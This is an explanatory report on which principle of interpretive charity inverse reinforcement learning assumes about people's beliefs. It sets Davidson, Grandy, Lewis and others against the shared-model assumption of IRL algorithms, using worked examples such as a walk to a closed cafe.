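# Which principle of charity inverse reinforcement learning applies to human beliefs

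## How a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that works out what a person wants from a record of what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each outcome or action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem in this form and assumed that the person always did the best thing available.

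One reason to infer people's goals from their behaviour is that people do many things well without being able to write down what they are aiming at. *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander's introduction to the field in The Gradient, uses driving as an example. Anyone who tried to specify good driving by hand would have to list everything a driver pays attention to, including red lights, pavements and pedestrians, and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Human drivers make these trade-offs all day, so an algorithm can try to infer the weights from their driving. Google Maps is the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Engineers there fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by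 16 to 24%.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, trace a larger ambition for IRL to Stuart Russell, which is that AI systems much more powerful than today's might use it to learn human values, represented by the reward function. But nobody can observe a person's reward function or beliefs. A driver who takes the slow road home may like the view, or may not know that the fast road has reopened, and the route is the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, an algorithm has to assume something about what drivers believe. Philosophers call assumptions of this sort principles of charity, and have long argued over them as part of the theory of how one mind interprets another.

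### States, actions and rewards

IRL describes the world using terms from the theory of sequential decisions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for a car, Steinhardt and Evans suggest its location and orientation. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as sending a signal to the steering or the brakes. The *transition model*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; for the car, it is the physics of driving. The *reward function* R(s, a) is how much the person values taking action a in state s. Together, these form a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

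The *learner*, the algorithm that watches the person, receives all of this except R, along with a record of states and the actions the person took in them. From these it has to infer the missing reward function. Steinhardt and Evans observe that this setup works well for learning from an expert parking a car, because engineers can log the controls and use a simulator for the transition model, T. It works much less well for videos or history books, because T is unknown and no one has sorted the record into states and actions.

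To connect rewards with actions the learner needs the expected value of each action, which counts what the action leads to as well as what it is worth in itself:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all the states that might come next. V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A student who revises every evening may get a negative R each evening and still have a high Q for revising, because revising leads to states with high V.

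Even when a person behaves optimally and the transition model is known, more than one reward function can explain the behaviour. Ng and Russell treat this as a key issue. The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere, meaning that the person wants nothing. Every policy is optimal under that function, so it fits any record of behaviour. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell prefer reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

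### Noisily optimal choice

Real people slip, dither and change their minds. If the learner insisted on perfect optimality, one wrong turn could rule out the driver's true reward function for good. Most later work therefore assumes *noisily optimal choice*, in which better actions are more likely but none is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to the person. Researchers also call this rule softmax or Boltzmann choice, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "Boltzmann-rational". β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability that the person picks the best action approaches 1.

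Explanations of the noise differ. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s. According to Rawat and Rust, they usually assume that the person always chooses the best action, for reasons that include passing tastes the observer cannot see. Some IRL methods treat the noise as error in optimizing, and others treat it as a built-in preference for varied behaviour. The formula is nearly the same in each case, so the choice of explanation often makes little difference to the inferred rewards.

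With the formula in hand the inference is an application of Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of every observed action under that candidate:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Inferring the reward R from a person's actions requires an assumption about how R leads to those actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that an IRL problem is incomplete until someone specifies a "model of behavior", the relationship between reward and policy that the algorithm must invert.

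That relationship involves more than the reward. Q contains a transition model, and a person deciding what to do can only use the one in their own head. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) uses two transition models, the real one and the agent's belief about it, called the *internal model*. In the paper's formula for the probability of a whole record, the real model gives the probability of each next state, and the internal model and the reward function together give the probability of each action. So the state that follows an action is direct evidence about how the world works, while the action is evidence about a mixture of what the person wants and what the person expects.

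### A walk to a closed cafe

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how this goes wrong. Someone goes from their house to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person has full knowledge, it will infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks, and miss that the person wanted a drink. The example has no numbers, but adding a few makes it a complete IRL problem.

The person can go to the cafe or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0. The trip itself is worth w, which is negative if the walk is a chore and positive if it is a pleasure. A drink is worth c. The person thinks that the trip will end in a drink with probability p. Going then has an expected value of pc + w, and with β set to 1 the choice formula becomes

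P(go) = exp(pc + w) / (exp(pc + w) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(pc + w)))

Setting β to 1 only fixes the units, since doubling both w and c while halving β would leave every probability as it was.

Let the true values be w = −1, c = 3 and p = 0.9, so the person mildly dislikes the walk, likes the drink a good deal, and is fairly sure of getting one. The expected value of going is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, and the person sets out on about 85% of evenings, although the cafe is closed and no trip will produce a drink. If the same person knew about the closure, p would be 0, the expected value would be −1, and the chance of going would be about 27%. The noise in the formula accounts for the occasional evening at home, but the gap between 27% and 85% comes entirely from a false belief that makes going more likely every evening. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant,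 Inconsistent Agents*, warn that a learner that treats systematic errors of this kind as random may infer the wrong preferences.

Now take the learner's side. It knows that the cafe is closed and it sees the person go, evening after evening, 85% of the time. From that frequency it can work back to the expected value of going, 1.7, and no further. (The general rule, which Rawat and Rust derive, is that choice probabilities reveal only the differences in expected value between actions.) Many different people would produce exactly this record:

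| Belief in a drink, p | Value of a drink, c | Value of the trip, w | Who this would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | −1 | Wants a drink, dislikes the walk, expects the cafe to be open |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | −1 | Wants a drink badly and thinks the odds are even |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | Expects the cafe to be open, has no interest in it, enjoys the walk |
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 | Likes the drink, knows the cafe is closed, enjoys the walk |
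| 0 | −10 | 1.7 | Detests the drink, knows the cafe is closed, enjoys the walk |

Another year of observation would make the estimate of pc + w more precise but leave p, c and w individually as uncertain as before. This is a simple example of a general limit on inferring a person's values from behaviour alone.

The belief p is a third unknown, and it also determines how much the learner can infer about the other two from a trip. Suppose the learner knows that w = −1 and considers it equally likely that the person wants the drink (c = 3) or is indifferent to it (c = 0). It then sees the person make one trip. If the learner assumes p = 0.9, the trip had a probability of 0.85 if the person wants the drink and 0.27 if the person is indifferent, so the probability that the person wants the drink rises to 76%. If it assumes p = 0.5, that probability rises to 70%. If it assumes p = 0, the probability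 stays at 50%, because a person who expects no drink will go or stay for reasons unconnected with drinks. After five trips in a row, the probability is 99.7% if the learner assumes p = 0.9 and still 50% if it assumes p = 0.

Evans and colleagues found the same dependence in a richer model, where an agent crosses a small grid of streets lined with places to eat, including a noodle shop that is closed. If the agent strongly believes the shop is open, a high value on noodles best explains its route. Without that belief, the model fits equally well whatever value the agent places on noodles.

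A learner must assume something about p before it can infer anything about c and w, and an unstated assumption affects the result as much as a deliberate one. The choice is easy in a narrow enough task. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of people picking their favourite photos from a display, where it is fair to assume full knowledge because everything relevant is on the screen. They do not think most real tasks are like that. If the learner assumes people have more information than they do, it may infer that they do not value something they merely failed to find. If it assumes they have less, it may classify a sensible plan as irrational. For example, the person at the door of the closed cafe might have a friend inside with a key.

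### Not knowing the situation and not knowing how things work

A person can be ignorant of the current state or have a mistaken model of what actions do, and the cafe story fits both descriptions. The number p does not distinguish between them, although the difference matters for how a learner represents belief.

A person who walks to a closed cafe expecting a drink can be described as ignorant of the state or as having a mistaken transition model. The first description has two possible states, cafe open and cafe closed. The person knows that walking to an open cafe yields a drink and walking to a closed one does not, but they don't know which state holds tonight, and they give "open" a probability of 0.9. Evans and colleagues represent ignorance this way, with a probability distribution over states, and compute the expected value of an action by averaging over it. The second description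 has a single starting state, "at home in the evening". The person's internal model gives the action "go" a 0.9 chance of leading to a drink, while the real transition model gives it no chance. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with errors of this second kind, where the person has the rules wrong.

The two versions give the same prediction for a single evening's choice. Averaging over the states gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same figure as in the mistaken transition model, so the person goes 85% of the time in both.

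Assuming that a person is unsure of the state and assuming that they have a mistaken transition model lead to different predictions once the person learns something. Say a neighbour mentions that the cafe's windows are dark, which is true on 80% of the evenings when it is closed and 10% of those when it is open. A person who is merely unsure of the state can apply Bayes' rule, and their confidence that the cafe is open drops from 0.9 to about 0.53. Their chance of going falls from 85% to 64%. If the learner instead assumes that the person has a fixed, mistaken transition model, it will still predict 85% after the neighbour's remark. To model ignorance of the state, the learner must track what the person has seen and heard, which a record of states and actions may not contain. Assuming a mistaken transition model removes that requirement, but treats the person as someone who does not update.

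In another of Steinhardt and Evans' cases, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. Either sort of error could explain this, and so could the person's values. They may believe that the drug works, a mistake about what the action does. They may have picked up the wrong pill, a mistake about the state they are in. Or they may know what they are taking and want its side-effects. A learner that sees only the person taking the drug has to choose among these explanations, which lead to different conclusions about what the person would want to be given next time.

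The last case does not fit either description well. A learner tries to infer someone's goals from their laptop keystrokes, and the person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. The person chose the passwords and knows how logging in works, so they were not missing information. They forgot, and the usual models of a rational agent with limited information do not easily capture which strings of characters people forget. Without a way to represent the forgetting, IRL might infer that the person's goal was to reset passwords.

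## What principles of interpretive charity ask an interpreter to assume

An interpreter of an unknown language faces one more unknown than a learner watching someone walk to a closed cafe. When Kurt says "Es regnet", he does so because of what he means by the words and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. The American philosopher Donald Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for working out what strangers mean and think without a dictionary, a shared culture or any prior knowledge of their psychology. He called the acceptance of a sentence a "vector of two forces", which here are meaning and belief. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, describes the resulting circle, in which the interpreter could use the sentences Kurt accepts as true to work out their meanings if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if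 she knew the meanings.

An action also has two hidden sources, in this case belief and desire rather than belief and meaning. Ludwig observes that "He stepped on the brakes to stop the car" explains the action only because the listener assumes the driver believed that brakes stop cars. The philosopher David Lewis combined all three unknowns in one problem. His imagined interpreter receives every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in situations that never arise, and has to derive what Karl believes, wants and means. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) explains that none of those facts may mention a mental state or a meaning. An IRL learner has no sentences to translate, but its only evidence is a record of what one person happened to do, which is far less than Lewis's interpreter gets.

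A principle of charity breaks the circle by assuming something about the person's beliefs before the evidence comes in. Philosophers have used such principles for two purposes, and the difference affects how much their counterexamples matter here. Lewis asked what makes it the case that Karl believes one thing and not another, and he said outright that he was not asking how anyone could find out. Quine, who brought charity into wide use, was mostly asking how a translator should proceed. Like the translator, an IRL learner has to guess what someone believes, and a principle that fails as a theory of what belief is could still be a good rule for doing that.

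### Agreement and truth

The name "principle of charity" comes from the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who in 1959 imagined a speaker, Charles, saying that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin grammatical construction, and was married to Boudica. Julius Caesar fits the first four descriptions, and another man fits only the last. Wilson's principle is to choose whoever makes the most of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" means Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about Boudica. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, points out that the principle gives this result whether or not Charles had any reason for what he said. He could have memorized a list of sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and by luck forgotten most of the false ones.

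In Quine's version, from 1960, a translator should suspect any translation that makes the locals appear to accept obvious contradictions, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this with Hume's argument about miracles, in which one chooses the less unlikely of two unlikely explanations. This weighing of likelihoods makes Quine's principle the closest in spirit to Bayesian inference. It is also narrower than Wilson's. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, quotes a later maxim of Quine's, "Save the obvious", which protects only what nearly everyone would accept without hesitation, such as that it is raining when they are standing in the rain. Jackman complains that Quine turned Wilson's account of what fixes the reference of a name into a common-sense tip for interpreters, but the tip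 is more useful to a learner than the account is.

In 1973 Davidson went much further and proposed maximizing agreement between interpreter and speaker, which meant making speakers right, in the interpreter's view, as often as possible. He reasoned that a belief can be mistaken only against a background of correct beliefs. Someone who says there is milk in the fridge may be wrong about the milk. But if they also do not believe that the house has a fridge or that fridges are cold, it becomes unclear whether they are talking about milk and fridges at all. This reasoning led Davidson to doubt that anyone had ever believed the earth was flat. Siantonas objects that Aristotle argued against people who did believe it, and that they were not especially unreasonable before the evidence came in.

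Thagard and Nisbett (1983) give the social scientists' version of the objection in *Rationality and Charity*. They argue that an anthropologist can understand a people's belief that sex has nothing to do with procreation without granting that the belief system around it contains any truth. *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters* (Reynolds 1993) contains a reply to this sort of case. Someone with no idea what clouds or the sun consist of still believes that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light, and that nobody can hit either with a stone. If the person lacked those beliefs too, an interpreter would have no grounds for saying that the person had views about clouds. The reply seems right, but it shows only that an interpreter must attribute such banal beliefs. The interpreter can still attribute almost any particular error that someone might plausibly make.

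In the same 1973 paper, Davidson shifted from maximizing agreement to "optimizing" it, since some mistakes are more likely than others. He later divided charity into two assumptions about the person being interpreted. *Coherence* is that the person is largely rational in both reasoning and acting. *Correspondence* is that the person is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would be. Ludwig finds three versions of correspondence in Davidson's work: that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they accept are mostly true, and that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. Ludwig argues that only the version about surroundings gives an interpreter somewhere to start. If Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings, and accepts "Es regnet" when it rains and not otherwise, then the belief behind the sentence is probably about rain.

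Coherence and correspondence need separate defences, since a victim of Descartes's deceiving demon could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything. Ludwig regards coherence as part of being an agent, because nobody would attribute beliefs and desires to something whose behaviour made no sense in terms of them. Davidson defended correspondence by arguing that language exists for communication, so any speaker must be open to correct interpretation on public evidence. Ludwig objects that communication requires only that people who believe similar things about their surroundings can interpret each other, not that anyone at all could interpret them correctly.

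The distinction applies to the choice formula in IRL. Noisily optimal choice is a coherence assumption, because it means that people tend to choose what is best given their own expectations and values. Any assumption that those expectations are accurate comes from the transition model the programmer uses to compute Q.

From an interpreter's own point of view, maximizing truth and maximizing agreement with her are always the same, because, as Reynolds puts it, she can maximize truth only as she sees it. They differ when she is wrong. Consider again a driver who takes the slow road home, past a fast road that was closed for repairs and has reopened. Suppose the learner's map still shows the closure, while the driver knows the road is open and prefers the view on the slow one. A learner that maximizes agreement will conclude that the driver believes the fast road is closed, and so learn nothing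 about the driver's preference for the view. An interpretation that maximized truth would have the driver knowing that the road is open, and would correctly explain the detour by the view.

Assuming that the driver's beliefs are true does not always work better than assuming that they agree with the learner's. Suppose the road reopened an hour ago and neither the learner nor the driver has heard. Assuming agreement gives the right answer, by luck, that the driver believes the road is closed. Assuming truth implies that the driver believes the road is open and avoids it anyway, when in fact they would gladly have taken it had they known. If the learner has heard and the driver has not, both assumptions give the wrong answer that the driver believes the road is open.

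### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson had an argument that the gap between agreement and truth could never be very wide. He first published it in 1977, in a paper on method in metaphysics, and used it again in 1983 against scepticism, the view that most of our beliefs about the world might be false. It asks what would happen if the interpreter knew everything. Reynolds reconstructs it in terms of possible worlds, an idiom Davidson himself avoided:

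1. Take any possible world with a believer in it.
2. There is another possible world exactly like it in every non-mental respect, apart from whatever it takes for that world to contain an omniscient interpreter, who knows all the facts that bear on interpretation and makes no mistakes in using them.
3. This interpreter discovers everything the believer believes.
4. Any interpreter must agree with most of the beliefs she attributes.
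5. Everything the omniscient interpreter believes is true, so most of what the believer believes is true in her world.
6. The two worlds are so alike that most of it must be true in the original world too.

If the argument works, nobody can be massively mistaken, and agreement with an interpreter who has the facts guarantees truth.

Reynolds defends Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton, who read it as a claim about what would be true if there were an omniscient interpreter. They object that the nearest world with such an interpreter might be very different from ours, in which case we could infer nothing about our own beliefs from its inhabitants' true ones. Reynolds's version avoids this by choosing a world for its resemblance to the original, whether or not it is the nearest one with an omniscient interpreter. Goldberg (2003) addresses another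 objection, that the argument establishes only that most beliefs could be true, which a sceptic can accept. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2007) reports that Davidson withdrew the argument 22 years after publishing it, but views it more favourably than he eventually did.

The objection Reynolds considers most important is aimed at the claim that any interpreter must agree with most of the beliefs she attributes. Ordinary interpreters have to start by assuming that people see what is in front of them, because they have little else to go on. An omniscient interpreter would not seem to need that assumption, since she could examine the person's brain or consider what their behaviour evolved to do. If a brain in a vat were wired to have experiences just like those of a person at a desk, she might read its beliefs from its neurons and conclude that nearly all of them were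 false. The British philosopher Colin McGinn reached the same conclusion using a different principle of charity, on which we should interpret creatures as trusting their own experience. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* also locates the weakness in Davidson's suggestion that an omniscient interpreter would attribute beliefs by the same methods as a fallible one.

Reynolds answers with an example in which aliens raise exact copies of human beings in empty space and feed them the stimulation they would have received on Earth. A copy seems to be miming, since she eats without food and gets into a car that is not there. Reynolds denies that she is massively mistaken, because her beliefs have adjusted over many years to the aliens' machinery, and she will go hungry or get hurt if she responds to it wrongly. I doubt many readers will share this intuition.

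A learner that has the real transition model is like the omniscient interpreter on a small scale, since it has all the facts within its model of the person's world. If it attributes beliefs on the basis of its own, it can only attribute true ones, so it has to explain a walk to a closed cafe by inferring that the person likes walking. Even a sound version of Davidson's argument would not justify this. The argument requires broad agreement across important topics, and Davidson always allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain. A person who is wrong about a cafe's opening hours still agrees with the learner about streets, doors, evenings and what coffee is. An IRL model leaves out those shared beliefs because they do not vary, and represents the few on which people might differ, so someone could be wrong about every belief in the model and still be right about most things.

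### Believing what we would believe in their place

Richard Grandy, writing in the same year as Davidson's agreement paper, thought that the purpose of translation was to predict behaviour. Since the best tool anyone has for that is their own mind, he proposed a *principle of humanity*, which asks us to interpret other people as having beliefs and desires connected in the way ours are, and so as believing what we would believe in their place, true or not. In his example, Paul is at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher with a martini is out of sight in the garden. Charity that maximizes truth takes Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, because then he has said something true. Grandy's principle gives the sensible reading, that Paul is wrong about the man in front of him, because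 in Paul's place we might easily make that mistake and would have no thoughts about someone we had never seen.

Davidson saw no real need to choose between maximizing truth and maximizing intelligibility. He said the point of charity was to make speakers intelligible, and Reynolds reads him as holding that the only way to maximize intelligibility is to maximize truth. The two largely coincide for beliefs about what is in plain view. But a driver who has not heard that a road has reopened may believe it is still closed, which is false but intelligible, and errors of that kind are the ones that mislead a learner.

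Lewis calls his principle in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) charity, but it is much closer to Grandy's. Karl, the person being interpreted, should come out believing what we would believe, and wanting what we would want, if we had lived his life. The interpreter assumes that Karl shares our basic values and our inductive method, meaning our way of getting from evidence to beliefs. Karl may then disagree with us about a great deal, as long as differences between his history and ours explain the disagreement.

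In later work Lewis separated two sorts of constraint, which Elliott calls principles of fit and principles of humanity. (Elliott picks the second label partly to keep the later view distinct from the 1974 one.) The main principle of fit is a version of expected-utility theory. Let P(x) be the probability the person gives to x being the way the whole world is, and U(x) how much the person would value that. After evidence e, the value of an action a to the person is

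Σ P(x | a, e) U(x)

with the sum running over every way the world might be. P and U fit a person if, whatever evidence the person received, the person would then choose an action that scores highest on this measure. U does the work that the reward function does in IRL, and P covers both the internal model and any uncertainty about the current state.

Very different pairs of P and U can fit the same person equally well, so Lewis added principles of humanity to choose among them. These are presumptions about which starting assumptions and basic desires a person is likely to have. He allowed that tastes differ, but thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. This is charity about desires, and in IRL the prior probability P(R) that a Bayesian learner gives to each reward function already plays the same part. A learner makes this kind of presumption when it assigns a low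 prior probability to anyone walking to a cafe while detesting what it sells.

Siantonas argues that Lewis's interpreter takes Karl to be as rational as possible, in his basic desires as well as his reasoning. Elliott calls this reading a myth, citing letters and papers in which Lewis says that ordinary people cut corners and that everyday psychology expects only "near-enough rationality". Elliott's reading is more convincing. The β in the choice formula crudely allows for imperfect rationality, but it treats the shortfall as random noise, whereas cutting corners tends to produce the same errors repeatedly.

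The weak point of the principle of humanity is the phrase "in their place". Thagard and Nisbett describe an experiment in which people judged whether days with an unusual proportion of boys among the newborns are more common at a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45. They tended to say that there was no difference. But if boys and girls are equally likely, boys make up more than 60% of births on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and about 7% at the larger. An interpreter who knows some statistics and imagines herself in the subjects' place will attribute the correct belief to them, unless she also imagines not knowing statistics. Stephen Stich, whom Thagard and Nisbett quote, thinks that we can comfortably describe errors we can imagine making, and that only errors we cannot imagine making undermine talk of beliefs and desires. McGinn accepted a limit of this kind for his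 own principle, saying that someone who systematically distrusted their own experience might exist but that nobody could interpret them.

### Knowledge in place of truth

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson raises a different objection to charity that maximizes truth. A translation scheme might happen to fit the grammar of a Stone Age people's language and turn many of the sentences they accept into truths of quantum mechanics. Charity that maximizes truth would count this in the scheme's favour, although nobody in the Stone Age could have known these truths. A defender of Davidson can answer that correspondence rules the scheme out, because nothing in those people's surroundings would have prompted beliefs about quantum mechanics. But this answer depends on how beliefs connect with the world, not only on whether they are true.

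Williamson proposes that we interpret people so as to maximize the number of their judgments that amount to knowledge. Mcglynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, describes an example Williamson uses to support this. Emanuel wrongly thinks that he can read a life story in a face. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many beliefs about "her" that are all false of Celia but happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. An interpreter who maximized true beliefs would take him to be thinking about Elsie, but one who maximized knowledge would choose Celia, because Emanuel can see that she is standing in front of him and none of his beliefs could be knowledge of Elsie. Williamson's explanation is that a causal link to something lets us think about it when the link also lets us gain knowledge of it.

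Jackman offers truth-maximizers a way to resist examples like this. He argues that the interpreter should give the most weight to the commitments a speaker would be most reluctant to give up, and should score the whole language together. Emanuel would presumably abandon his theory of faces before he gave up the belief that the woman he was thinking about was in front of him. With those weights, maximizing truth might favour Celia too.

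Mcglynn's counterexample to Williamson is set in a drug trial. Jane has taken a hallucinogen and seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane focuses on Helen and thinks, correctly, that she has freckles and green eyes. Jane doesn't know these things, because she is aware that she is hallucinating and could easily have been looking at one of the hallucinated people. Yet she is plainly thinking about Helen. In reply to a different case, Williamson has suggested that a link to an object can determine what a thought is about if the link would provide knowledge in other circumstances, and the same could be said of Jane. Mcglynn admits having no counterexample to this weaker claim, but thinks it is too weak to be worth much. Siantonas, by contrast, builds a theory on the similar idea that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person has the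 best dispositions to acquire knowledge, even if they fail to acquire it on this occasion.

Al-Khalfa raises a simpler difficulty in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*. You know a butcher named Jones. One day you see Smith raking leaves, mistake him for Jones, and spend the day learning all about him. On one way of counting, more of your sentences now express knowledge if "Jones" means Smith, so maximizing knowledge implies that the name has changed its meaning, but it has not. Al-Khalfa tries several other ways of counting and finds problems with each. Maximizing true belief faces similar problems.

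Most of these cases concern which person a name or pronoun refers to, a question that a learner with a fixed list of states never has to answer. The idea of a channel still applies to such a learner. If a road reopened an hour ago with no announcement, a driver who believed it was open would be right by luck. A lucky guess is not knowledge, so charity that maximizes knowledge removes the reason for attributing that belief. It does not favour the belief that the road is still closed either, because a false belief is not knowledge. To attribute the belief that it is closed, the learner has to ask what someone who saw last week's sign would think, which is Grandy's question.

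### When evidence should override charity

Thagard and Nisbett were less interested in which principle is correct than in how strictly an interpreter should apply it. They distinguish five levels of strictness. At level 1 the interpreter does not assume in advance that people are irrational, and at level 2 she gives that interpretation no special favour. At level 3 she calls people irrational only if she has an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly. At level 4 she requires overwhelming evidence, and at level 5 she never calls them irrational. Thagard and Nisbett defend level 3. In the hospital experiment, for example, psychologists can identify the subjects' mistake as ignoring the sample size, and can show that people make the same mistake elsewhere.

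Ludwig responds to this general line of argument that such experiments cannot show people to be irrational overall, because experimenters can identify a mistake only by assuming that the subjects understood the question and were trying to answer it. This is fair, but it does not refute level 3, since Thagard and Nisbett are discussing particular errors, not reason in general. A learner also needs to identify particular errors correctly.

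Thagard and Nisbett's discussion of choice bears most closely on IRL. When people bet badly in experiments, some critics defend the assumption of rationality by saying that the subjects wanted amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett grant that this may sometimes be true, but they want independent evidence for it. A learner that can't attribute false beliefs does the same thing as these critics when it changes the reward function until the behaviour looks sensible. Drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, Thagard and Nisbett add that if we assume other people reason well, we will tend to attribute harmful actions to bad motives.

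### The principles as constraints on a learner

None of these philosophers was writing about reward functions. The translation below is this report's own analysis, as is the matching of algorithms to principles based on it.

To make the translation, let M stand for the person's internal model and let the learner infer it along with the reward function:

P(R, M | record) ∝ P(R) × P(M) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, M) × P(a₂ | s₂, R, M) × …

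Writing the prior as P(R)P(M) treats values and beliefs as independent before any evidence comes in, which is a simplification. P(R) represents the charitable assumptions about desires, and P(M) represents those about beliefs. The principle of charity determines which models get a high P(M), and its strength determines how much lower the others' probabilities are. At level 5, every model but one has a probability of zero, and no observed behaviour can change that. At level 4, the other models have small probabilities that evidence can overcome. If a learner already knew how much the person walking to the closed cafe liked drinks and disliked walking, and gave the false belief that the cafe was open a probability of one in a thousand, seven trips in a row would make that belief the more likely explanation.

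| Principle | Internal models the learner may attribute | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Quine's maxim | Any model without errors that almost nobody makes | Gives way when every other explanation is even less likely |
| Agreement-maximizing charity (Davidson, 1973) | The model closest to the learner's own transition model | Across beliefs as a whole, with room for errors the learner can explain |
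| Truth-maximizing charity | The model closest to the real dynamics, which the learner knows only through its own model | As for agreement |
| Coherence | Any model on which the person's actions make sense, accurate or not | Very strongly, though it allows lapses |
| Correspondence | Models that are accurate about what the person can perceive | For the most part; individual errors are possible |
| Principle of humanity (Grandy) | The model we would have, given the person's evidence and situation | As strongly as the person resembles us |
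| Lewis's charity (1974) | The model that our inductive method would produce from the person's evidence, together with a prior on R that favours our basic values | As a presumption that behaviour can defeat |
| Knowledge-maximizing charity (Williamson) | Models that credit the person with what they had a way of finding out, and give no credit for lucky guesses | Across judgments as a whole |
| Level 3 charity (Thagard and Nisbett) | Accurate models, plus inaccurate ones that come with a supported account of the error | Gives way to ordinary evidence |

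## The view that the person shares the learner's model of the world

Standard IRL algorithms assume that the person's internal model of the world is the same as the learner's. Under this *shared-model assumption*, the person expects each action to have exactly the consequences that the learner's transition model predicts. This amounts to a prior P(M) that assigns probability 1 to the learner's model and 0 to every other model. Reddy, Dragan and Levine point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that most existing algorithms equate the user's internal model with the real one. The papers that introduced those algorithms rarely present this as a claim about what people believe, and instead build it into their notation.

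### One transition model in two places

Ng and Russell's original test of whether a reward function explains someone's behaviour already contains the assumption. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for a university course on robot learning, derives the test in a few lines. Suppose the person takes action 1 in every state and the reward depends only on the state. Action 1 is the best choice if no alternative leads to states with a higher value V. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does, so it drops out and leaves

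P₁V ≥ PₐV for every alternative action a

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities for the two actions. V also depends on P₁, because it adds up the rewards the person will collect by continuing to take action 1. P describes how the environment responds, but the inequality describes a comparison the person makes. For someone with an internal model M, the inequality should be M₁V ≥ MₐV, with V also computed from M. Using P throughout implicitly assumes that M equals P.

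Bayesian IRL replaces strict optimality with noisy choice but keeps the single transition model. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts from Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of IRL, in which the learner receives measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of "the sensory inputs to that agent", and a model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir restate the problem as a Markov decision process, which drops the sensory inputs and assumes that the agent can see the current state. They then list two assumptions about the expert: that the expert is trying to maximize total reward, and that the expert's policy is fixed and does not depend on earlier observations. They don't list knowledge of the transition probabilities as an assumption, but they make the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the action's value to someone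 who plans perfectly with the real probabilities. Their α plays the same role as β, and they describe it as confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. If the expert acts on a false belief, the method can therefore explain the action only as noise in the expert's choices or as the result of an unusual reward function.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assign probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions, with each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and wrote that "the structure of the world (i.e., the road network) is known". They don't specify who knows it, but the learner has a map of more than 300,000 road segments, and the method treats the drivers as having the same map.

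When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method departs a little from the learner's probabilities. It averages the exponentials of the possible values and then takes the logarithm, which gives extra weight to good outcomes. For a 50% chance of a drink worth 3, it uses log(0.5 × e³ + 0.5 × e⁰) ≈ 2.36 instead of the expected value of 1.5, as if the person believed the chance was 79%. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, remove it by using the expectation of what follows each action. They remark that an agent "may have a model for the distribution of future states", but their algorithm computes the expectation from the "known dynamics". For games between several agents, they also assume that each agent knows the others' utilities and policies.

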